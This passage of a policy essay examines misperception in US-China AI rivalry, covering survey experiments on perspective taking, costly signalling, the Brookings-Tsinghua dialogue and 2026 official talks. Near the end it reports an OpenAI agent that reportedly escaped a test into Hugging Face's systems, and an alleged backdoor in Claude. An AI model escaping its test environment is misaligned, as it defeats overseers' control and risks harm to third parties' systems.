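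- people can sometimes tell defensive weapons from offensive ones;
- the two economies depend on each other;
- both countries have nuclear weapons;
- the dilemma is reciprocal.

None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. The fourth is important for AI because it states directly what two matching lists on a workshop wall are supposed to show. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek had asked respondents to imagine the other side's view, so respondents could still imagine something hostile. Bell and Quek's prompt gave people the less hostile explanation, but it did not clearly reduce the sense of threat either. The two waves fell on either side of the October 2022 chip controls, so the result does not depend on a single bad moment in relations.

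A survey prompt is a weak version of a workshop. The respondent reads it alone, answers soon afterwards and can't ask anyone whether it is true. A workshop participant hears about the other side's fear from someone who holds it, tries to restate it, gets corrected and has a night to think it over. That could easily have a larger effect, but the results could also be misleading, because people who spend time together may report warmer opinions out of politeness. Specialists with published views on China or the United States also have more to lose by changing their minds than anonymous respondents do.

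Some theorists would expect even a successful workshop to matter little. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always in a security dilemma, which almost always makes them compete. On this view, officials who fully understood a rival's fear would still have to prepare for the worst. Bell and Quek's results are consistent with this view but don't prove it, because they studied public perceptions and Rosato's theory is about how states behave.

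### Who responds to perspective taking

Don Casler and Dylan Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans whether the United States should ratify a hypothetical treaty on climate change or nuclear proliferation. They asked a random share of them to first consider the treaty from the perspective of the leader of China or India. Taking that perspective raised support only marginally overall, they write in *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* on the JOP Blog.

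The average effect was small, but it was much larger among independents and moderate Republicans. Democrats were already more likely to favour international cooperation, so fewer of them could shift towards it, and people with weaker party loyalties held less settled views. An organiser who wants a workshop to change minds might therefore invite people who have not yet taken a public position on the AI race, though they may have less influence on policy.

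Further tests suggested that the prompt worked mainly by making people feel warmer towards the other country, and that it did little to change how they reasoned about strategy. Warmer feelings may be enough to win support for a climate treaty that benefits everyone, but they are less likely to persuade an American that a Chinese purchase of AI chips is defensive.

### Making an effort and getting it right

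People can try hard to understand someone else's fear and still get it wrong. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) describes a survey experiment with 839 Americans. Half of them explained why they found either climate change or illegal immigration dangerous by rating the relevance of nine concerns, such as bodily harm or financial loss. The other half guessed how people who worried about the issue would rate the same concerns.

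Worried people had many different reasons, so Landau-Wells mapped the range of ratings they gave or might plausibly have given, and counted any guess within that range as accurate. She then compared the results with 500 sets of random answers.

Participants who themselves thought the issue was dangerous guessed well. Sharing that belief raised the odds of an accurate guess by two to three times, and neither party nor ideology explained the difference. Participants who did not share it were no more accurate than chance. Their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random answers would have been, which suggests they were trying but misunderstood the people they were thinking about. Considering those people's emotions first did not significantly help.

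This is discouraging for the AI race, because the observers who most need to understand a rival's fear may be the worst at imagining it. The American in the earlier Bayesian example thought that China had nothing to fear from the United States. If Landau-Wells's result carries over, asking him to put himself in China's place would not help much, because he would look for a danger he doesn't believe in. Guessing about a secretive foreign rival should also be harder than what her participants did, which was to guess about fellow Americans who had no reason to deceive them.

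It would be better to ask someone. Abbe recommends "active perspective seeking", or looking for information that could prove one's assumptions wrong. Role reversal includes this step, unlike a survey prompt.

Thinking about similarities can sometimes help too. Abbe describes research in which American and British students overestimated how collectivist Chinese students were. American adults who had first thought about what they had in common with a Chinese student judged Chinese values more accurately. In another study, Americans who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume that Chinese citizens shared their wish to reduce military activity in the South China Sea. That assumption is more generous, but it may just be mirror imaging.

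### Understanding a competitor

Abbe describes a paradox in which competition makes understanding a rival both more important and harder. She cites a meta-analysis of situations where people had both shared and conflicting interests. Perspective taking generally helped the person who did it but produced joint benefits only when both parties saw the task as collaborative.

Taking another person's perspective can have opposite effects in cooperative and competitive settings. Students in China's Zhejiang province who took a partner's perspective in a money game sent the partner more money under cooperative conditions and less under competitive ones. Jason Pierce and colleagues found that taking a competitor's perspective made people more willing to lie. A person who imagines what a selfish opponent is planning can easily conclude that he needs to protect himself first.

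An experiment in Canada is closer to the problem of AI. Pairs of participants negotiated face to face over several rounds of a simulated arms race, with each person trying to maximise their own gains. When both members of a pair took the other's perspective, they tended to achieve greater joint gains and more peaceful outcomes. Pairs with more empathy, meaning that they felt concern for the other person and shared their feelings, had fewer peaceful outcomes. These were correlations, so people who are good at perspective taking may simply be better negotiators. Still, the result gives some support to exercises in which both sides try to understand each other rather than sympathise with each other.

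In a second, less encouraging study of negotiations between East Asians and North Americans, those who took the other culture's perspective claimed more value for themselves without creating more for the pair. This result makes Kelman's rule that participants analyse the conflict rather than negotiate look sensible. If a government sends people to a workshop to find out what the other side might concede, perspective taking could make them better at extracting concessions without making them more trusting.

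The choice of facilitator may also matter. Abbe cites research finding that, among people with a strong need for quick, definite answers, Americans preferred a neutral third party to help with a conflict, while Chinese participants preferred someone they knew. Two facilitators whom neither group has met would suit the American preference better. If they met each group separately beforehand, they would at least be more familiar to the Chinese participants.

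### Insight in a committee

Officials usually make AI policy in groups. In three large experiments, Kertzer and three co-authors tested whether groups are less prone than individuals to biases that can make people more hawkish. These include thinking less of a proposal because a rival made it and assuming that harmful acts were deliberate. Groups were just as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader. Diverse groups did no better than more uniform ones, and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

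In another group experiment, Kertzer and colleagues studied how people judge an adversary's resolve, meaning its determination to stand firm. Groups began with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less after receiving new information. Dislike may raise such estimates further. Chubb (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, found that people with negative feelings towards China considered it more resolved.

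This is a problem for anyone returning from a workshop. An American who now believes that Beijing is frightened might persuade one colleague in conversation but not a committee that has already formed its view of China. It would be better to talk to the committee's members before they meet.

Kertzer's meta-analysis of 162 pairs of experimental results found smaller differences between political elites and the public than political scientists usually assume, so there is no strong reason to expect such officials to respond much better to a prompt than the public does. He and two colleagues also found that people who rely on intuition favour retaliation but tend towards diplomacy when they think carefully, so a slow meeting might achieve something that a quick survey can't.

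### What real workshops have changed

Few researchers have compared workshop participants with similar people who did not attend. One of the best attempts is *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (2005), in which Deepak Malhotra and Sumanasiri Liyanage followed up a four-day workshop for young people from different ethnic groups in Sri Lanka. A year later, participants expressed more empathy for members of the other groups than two sets of non-participants did. They also gave more money to help poor children from another ethnic group, so the difference extended to their behavior.

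Malhotra and Liyanage did not choose the participants at random, and these young people had no control over the country's civil war, which soon resumed. Their empathy and donations also do not show whether they felt less threatened. The Canadian arms race simulation is a reason not to assume that more empathy would lead to safer decisions.

Emile Bruneau and Rebecca Saxe tested something close to role reversal in *The Power of Being Heard* (2012). In pairs of Israelis and Palestinians, one person wrote about the difficulties of life in their own society and the other summarised the account. Israelis' attitudes improved more when they summarised, and Palestinians' improved more when an Israeli summarised their account. Palestinians who wrote about the same subject without an Israeli partner did not change their attitudes. The researchers thought the difference in power between the groups might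 explain why they responded differently.

If so, the group that feels weaker may need to be heard before it can benefit from hearing the other side. That would fit the 2016 surveys, in which Chinese respondents reacted badly to being asked for the American perspective. It would also be a reason to let Chinese participants explain their worries about the chip controls before they argue the American side. But the evidence is thin, because China is far more powerful than the Palestinians, and some Americans feel their own country is the one under threat.

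Friendship may help a change in attitudes last. In *Befriending the Enemy* (2016), Juliana Schroeder and Jane Risen studied Israeli and Palestinian teenagers at a three-week summer camp in the United States. Those who made a friend from the other side became more positive about that side, and friendship was still linked to more positive attitudes after they went home. The study had no comparison group, and teenagers who were already open to the other side may have made such friends more easily.

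No comparable evaluation of an American-Chinese workshop on AI seems to exist. Organisers could run one by inviting twice as many suitable people as they have places for and drawing lots to decide who attends. Both groups would rate the two countries' AI programmes before the workshop, a week afterwards and a year later. With twelve people in each group, only a very large effect would be distinguishable from chance, so the organisers would have to combine results from many workshops.

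### Signals that a greedy state would not send

A participant who comes home convinced that the other government is frightened will meet the objection that a greedy government would also want to look frightened. Better understanding can't answer this objection, but a costly signal might, which is an act that shows a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would be unwilling to do it.

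The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a model in which two states that want only safety can always find such a signal, however little they trust each other at first. They begin with an issue important enough that a greedy state would take advantage, but not so important that a state seeking only safety would be afraid to cooperate. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested the model with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates at Purdue University.

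A computer paired the players and privately assigned each one to be a security seeker or greedy. They knew only the chance that their counterpart was a security seeker: one in three, one in two or two in three. Both players chose to cooperate or defect, saw the result and then chose again. These were the payoffs in the second round:

| Player's type and choice | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
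|---|---|---|
| Security seeker cooperates | $1.00 | $0 |
| Security seeker defects | $0.67 | $0.33 |
| Greedy player cooperates | $0.67 | $0 |
| Greedy player defects | $1.00 | $0.33 |

A greedy player always earns more in this round by defecting. For a security seeker, the best choice depends on *p*, the probability that the counterpart will cooperate. Cooperating earns *p* dollars on average, while defecting earns 0.67*p* + 0.33(1 − *p*). Cooperating therefore earns more only if *p* is above about one half.

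Suppose the counterpart has a one-in-three chance of being a security seeker. Cooperating in the second round is then a bad bet unless the first round raises that probability above one half. By Bayes' rule, a cooperative first move does this only if security seekers are more than twice as likely as greedy players to make one. Greedy players will also cooperate if the first round is nearly worthless, so that they can exploit the other player in the second, and frightened security seekers will defect if the first round is worth too much.

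Yoder and Haynes varied the first round's stakes from one-fifth to twice those of the second round. At the lowest stakes, security seekers made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves, so such a move revealed little about a player's motives. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85%, but many no longer dared to cooperate. Pairs of security seekers were most likely to end up cooperating at intermediate stakes, as Kydd had predicted.

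These pairs still often failed to cooperate. Even at the best level of stakes, just over 40% cooperated in the second round, rising to 54% when initial trust was high. When trust was low, between 60% and 80% ended in conflict at middling stakes, although neither player had anything to gain from it. Players whose pessimism led them to defect when cooperation would have earned them more money guessed their counterpart's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

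This suggests that workshops could be modestly useful. The trust they build may achieve little by itself, but it may make a later signal more likely to work. It would also make a government easier to exploit if the rival were greedy, so it makes sense to start with a signal of moderate importance. For AI, a joint statement about safety is probably too easy to make to reveal anything, while stopping all advanced training would be too frightening to try first. Letting foreign experts inspect how chips are used in one large data centre might fall in between. Real governments would find this harder than the students did, because nobody can tell them the true probability that a rival is greedy.

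### How Americans react to Chinese reassurance

In December 2022, Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, surveyed 1,270 American foreign policy experts (former officials, think tank researchers and academics) and 1,931 members of the public about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Everyone read that Wang Yi, then China's foreign minister, had called worries about the programme overstated. Some read only this, and the rest also read one of three reasons. Respondents rated the threat on a scale from 0 to 6.

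| Wang's reason | Main effect on perceived threat |
|---|---|
| China is waiving and restructuring African countries' debts | Down 0.50 among think tank researchers |
| Africa and the United States can both benefit | Down about 0.53 among Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts |
| The United States also invests in Africa, so criticism of China is a double standard | Up about 0.23 among former officials and the public |

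The third reason, an appeal to symmetry, backfired. Wang was in effect telling Americans that China was only doing what they did. Lin and Ralston suspect that people who don't see China as an equal hear a demand for fairness as a challenge to American primacy. Even when the double standard is real, a Chinese official who points it out may make matters worse. This is another reason to let workshop participants find the matches themselves.

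Former officials, the group closest to policy, saw more threat than any other group, by 0.82 to 1.07 points, and none of the three messages reassured them. The debt relief was only a weak test of a costly signal, because respondents read a minister's description of it and could not check that it had happened. The survey took place two months after the chip controls, but it was about ports and railways, so its numbers may not apply to AI.

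Other experiments also suggest that actions reassure people more than statements. In *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, Powers and Strange (2023) described a hypothetical rising power to American think tank staff and members of the public, varying both its statements and its conduct in foreign aid and investment. Conduct that supported the existing international order generally lowered perceived threat more than statements did. Reassuring statements helped considerably when the conduct matched them.

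Governments can also overestimate how clear their signals are. In three experiments described on the University of Hong Kong page, Quek found that determined players were more likely to send costly signals that they would stand firm, but their opponents did not give way as the players expected. The experiments were about threats, but a government that gives up something valuable to reassure a rival could be disappointed in the same way.

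A government that makes a concession also has to defend it at home. Quek and John Koo ran an experiment during the US-China trade war and found that Beijing could reduce public disapproval of backing down by presenting it as a win. Washington could undermine that effort by presenting its own actions as a win, even if it was the one backing down. An American president who hoped China would reciprocate a concession on chips might do better not to boast about the deal.

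## What American and Chinese participants in AI dialogues have said to each other

Americans and Chinese have discussed AI and national security in private since October 2019, and their governments held official meetings in May 2024 and September 2026. Nearly all of these talks were closed to the public, so the public record consists of official statements and what participants chose to say afterwards. It still includes several complaints that both sides made about each other, and one fairly good example of two groups correcting the same mistake about each other.

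### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The best-documented talks are a Track II dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Several participants described it in a public Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Xiao Qian recalled that the idea came out of a July 2019 conference at Tsinghua, when Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the Tsinghua centre. Talk of an arms race had worried Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings. He mentioned the alarm that AlphaGo caused, which also features in most Chinese accounts of the 2017 plan.

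By January 2025 the two teams had met eleven times, in third countries and, during the pandemic, online. Colin Kahl leads the American team, and the Chinese team draws on nearly 30 experts, not all of whom attend each round. The Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, supports the work. For the first few years the participants published nothing. Meserole thought this privacy, along with dinners and conversations between sessions, helped build trust.

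Meserole was proudest of the memos each team wrote before the early rounds about how it thought AI systems could fail. He explained that if each side believes the other doesn't understand these failures, both have a reason to skimp on safety, because they expect a reckless rival to deploy first. Once the teams had read each other's memos, it was harder to claim that the other side's experts were ignorant. Meserole said this helped the teams answer people who wanted to rush out military AI before it was ready.

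This is the clearest case in the record of a mirrored belief being corrected, but the belief was about competence, not motives. Even a greedy state wants its weapons to work, so an American could learn that Chinese experts worry about malfunctions and still think Beijing wants to dominate Asia. Meserole also didn't name any official who changed a decision because of the memos.

The teams used war games too. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, wrote scenarios about accidents with AI-enabled weapons without revealing which country had caused the accident. When the teams met in person, she put Americans and Chinese on the same side. The Chinese team sometimes wrote the scenarios, and Schneider found the choice of subjects revealing because each team picked the dangers that worried it most. Lu Chuanying, who played in the games, remembered that nobody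 wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone stressed keeping people in charge.

Schneider's method resembles the exercise with unnamed passages, but she removed the question of blame so that the players would think about a danger they shared, not to test for a double standard.

### The glossary and the disagreement about AGI

The teams found early on that they were using the same words to mean different things. They formed a working group on terminology and published a glossary in August 2024. Xiao said they were encouraged by the five official nuclear powers, which had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

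Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who joined the working group in 2023, found the differences as useful as the agreed definitions. When the group discussed "meaningful human control", for instance, it tried to trace how each country's technical traditions and ideas about security shaped what the phrase meant there. She also thought the glossary gave the teams something to work on when bad relations had made other subjects difficult.

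Kahl and Forrest both connected the dialogue to a later agreement between governments. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said the Track II teams had already found they agreed on this. Forrest went further and credited the progress to the glossary. That claim is too strong, because the United States had adopted the principle for its own forces in 2022. The dialogue may have helped by showing that China might accept it too, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

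AGI divided the teams more. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, had the impression that the Chinese participants were more doubtful that AGI would come soon, or at all. Dong attributed this partly to philosophy, saying that Chinese thinkers tend to see intelligence as an endless process of learning from experience. She also said that Chinese start-ups have to make money sooner and so concentrate on products. Lu did not believe that current methods would lead to AGI, while Xiao said that Chinese scientists argued fiercely about it.

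The commercial explanation has held up better. In a September 2026 essay on the renewed official dialogue, Xiao noted that the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu were discussing AGI in public. The companies' prospects had changed over the previous twenty months, while a philosophical tradition is unlikely to have changed in that time. Even so, when Lehane sent his warning to the White House in early 2025, any American who had attended these sessions would have known that Chinese experts were far from agreed on AGI.

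Each side also gave its own country credit for restraint. A journalist asked the panel how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared, and at first nobody answered. Schneider then said the United States had been quick to develop and publish policies on the ethical use of AI in war, whereas she was still waiting for Chinese ones. When another question raised the possibility of an arms race, Lu said China was very concerned about it and was holding itself back. Schneider's claim is easier to check because the American policies are public, but a published policy does not prove that an army follows it. Neither speaker called the other country aggressive, so their answers fit only half of Bronfenbrenner's pattern, though they may have been franker in private.

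### Mutual interest without trust

In 2025 Xiao said that the dialogue had built mutual understanding and trust among the experts. R. David Edelman, another American participant, was more sober about the governments. He told Hass in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference, that the dialogue took place "in a context not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Both can be right, since the experts can trust each other without trusting each other's governments. Edelman compared the situation to the Cold War, when Americans and Soviets negotiated over shared dangers despite their hostility.

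The two countries' shared interest is easiest to see when the threat is a third party. Edelman said that both were worried about terrorists or criminals using AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks. American and Chinese officials can discuss these threats without first deciding which country is the aggressor. For the same reason, agreement about them is little evidence of how the two countries see each other.

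Edelman was more struck by hearing Chinese participants admit that their government couldn't keep up with technology. Americans say this about Washington so often that it has become a cliché. But Jervis thought that people routinely see a rival as more centralised and disciplined than it is, and an American who pictures the Chinese government directing every laboratory would not expect this admission. It is plausible because it is unflattering, though a government might also say it to avoid blame for what its companies do.

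Supporters of Track II acknowledge its limits. Edelman valued it because experts can explore ideas while their governments keep "total deniability", but that deniability also lets the governments ignore the results. Hass described progress as jagged, with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. Xiao told the webinar that each new round of sanctions made the conversations harder.

### Geneva, May 2024

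The first official talks, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, went badly. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. Both governments publicly called the discussion candid and agreed that AI brought risks as well as benefits. But the Americans also said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

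These complaints mirror each other, with each government naming the other's conduct as the problem. They are also connected, because Washington restricted chip sales partly in the belief that China misused AI, and Beijing saw the restrictions as proof that the United States wanted to hold it back. An American delegate could have left Geneva thinking that China had changed the subject to avoid discussing surveillance, and a Chinese delegate could have left thinking that the Americans had used safety as an excuse to lecture. Neither delegation published its replies to the other, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone tried to answer the other side's complaint.

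Hass later called the talks "shambolic". He blamed poor preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations about the agenda and what they might achieve. The delegations fit his explanation, since the Americans sent technology specialists and the Chinese sent a diplomat who dealt with the United States. But Hass was not in government at the time, and better preparation would have solved only part of the problem, because the two sides could have agreed on an agenda in advance and still disagreed about whether chip controls belonged on it.

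More than two years passed before the governments held another official meeting on AI.

### Xiao Qian's account of reciprocal suspicion

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart an official dialogue. Hass thought they had created an expectation of progress because they knew they would meet again in September. The mood had worsened by the time Xiao wrote about the dialogue's prospects. Besides the quarrel over distillation, Xiao described each country treating the other's products as a possible means of spying or sabotage. The United States had restricted Chinese humanoid robots and network-connected power inverters, and American officials were considering security reviews of Chinese AI models. A Chinese national database of software vulnerabilities listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

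Xiao feared that this exchange would escalate and ruin the dialogue before it started. The two sides of the exchange look alike, and each government could sincerely describe its own measures as precautions. The suspicions may still be justified, because software can contain backdoors and both countries have capable intelligence services. Inspecting the product would settle more than discussing motives.

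Xiao also found contradictions in both governments' policies. Washington wanted to discuss the risks of frontier AI with China while treating China's frontier AI as a threat. Beijing kept asking for substantive technical talks but had not published an agenda, so the Americans were largely setting it. This criticism is more even-handed than Xiao's earlier essay, which asked only Washington to change its mindset. An American reader might still notice that the list of hostile acts includes more American acts than Chinese ones and omits the Chinese cyber intrusions that Washington complains about most.

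The essay argues that misperception could be more dangerous with AI than with most technologies. If an AI system malfunctions and damages another country's network, the victims may have very little time to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. People who already think the rival is aggressive will tend to assume an attack. Xiao therefore suggested that the governments begin by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Xiao also gave an example of useful cooperation, in which a freely available model from the Chinese company Zhipu helped to contain an OpenAI agent that had reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models.

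### The official dialogue in 2026

The governments met again in September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent led a conversation on AI during trade talks in New York, according to a statement from China's Commerce Ministry carried by CCTV News. The ministry and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) both call it the first AI dialogue, apparently counting only those within the trade negotiations. The conversation seems to have been brief. A Chinese source close to the negotiations said that time had been very tight and that the two countries would take up specific issues in November, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss at November's AI dialogue").

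*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that, at almost the same time, Trump was publicly rejecting new guardrails on AI because he wanted to protect the American lead. A president who thinks safety rules help a rival will find it hard to promise any when negotiating with that rival.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The accounts of the next summit, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ more.

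| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| AI at the Shenzhen summit | Bessent: both leaders agreed that people must be involved in military decisions | Xinhua: Xi said that AI must always remain under human control |

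Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, Xi had agreed to the new term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". A Chinese official who took the American term literally could think that Washington wanted to talk only about AI far beyond human ability, or that it already expected to build it. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had spent years on a glossary to prevent this sort of confusion.

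On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Chinese commentators had similar ideas. The article on 华尔街见闻 proposed common definitions of serious risk, and rules on which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it doesn't. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next", 2026), in the Chinese magazine Caixin, proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

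It is unconfirmed whether the November round took place. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention one, and a Caixin caption on 24 November still described it as scheduled for that month. Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, so the White House may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange it had promised.

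After the summit, Bessent presented an understanding on human control of military AI as one of its main achievements. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a person. A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Either version would go beyond the nuclear agreement of 2024, but Xinhua reported only Xi's general remark about human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Without a text or a way to check compliance, a greedy state could agree to it as easily as a frightened one, so agreement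 reveals little about either side's motives.

In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. This is the American half of a mirror-image perception, in which the American lead is protection and Chinese technology is the threat. Qing Yuan had expressed the Chinese half on 16 November, complaining about American export controls in a *Qiushi* essay. That Monday, the Commerce Department moved to tighten chip restrictions again, including on chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

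Xiao had asked both governments in September to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington could reply that it was closing a known gap and that its reason for doing so held regardless of the timing. A Chinese delegation preparing for Shenzhen would probably have seen the move as pressure.

By early December 2026, American and Chinese officials had met at least once in the official dialogue. They had promised to keep talking, agreed to set up an incident channel, and reached a loosely worded understanding about military AI. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

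### What nobody has published

No one has published an evaluation of any of these talks, either by comparing participants' ratings of the other country's motives before and after a meeting or by comparing participants with similar experts who didn't attend. Most of the people who describe the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue in public organise it or have attended for years, so they probably found it worthwhile. Participants who became more suspicious would have little reason to say so in a webinar, and Chinese participants might also have to worry about how it sounded in Beijing.

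No public evidence shows that any US-China AI dialogue has run an image exchange, role reversal or joint timeline. The memos, unnamed scenarios and glossary come closest, but they dealt mainly with the technology. Participants may have discussed motives at length in private, but none has described hearing a rival explain its fears and concluding that the explanation was true.

The early memos may record what each team expected the other to know about AI failures. If so, publishing them would let outsiders check whether both teams underestimated each other, and by how much, instead of relying on Meserole's memory.
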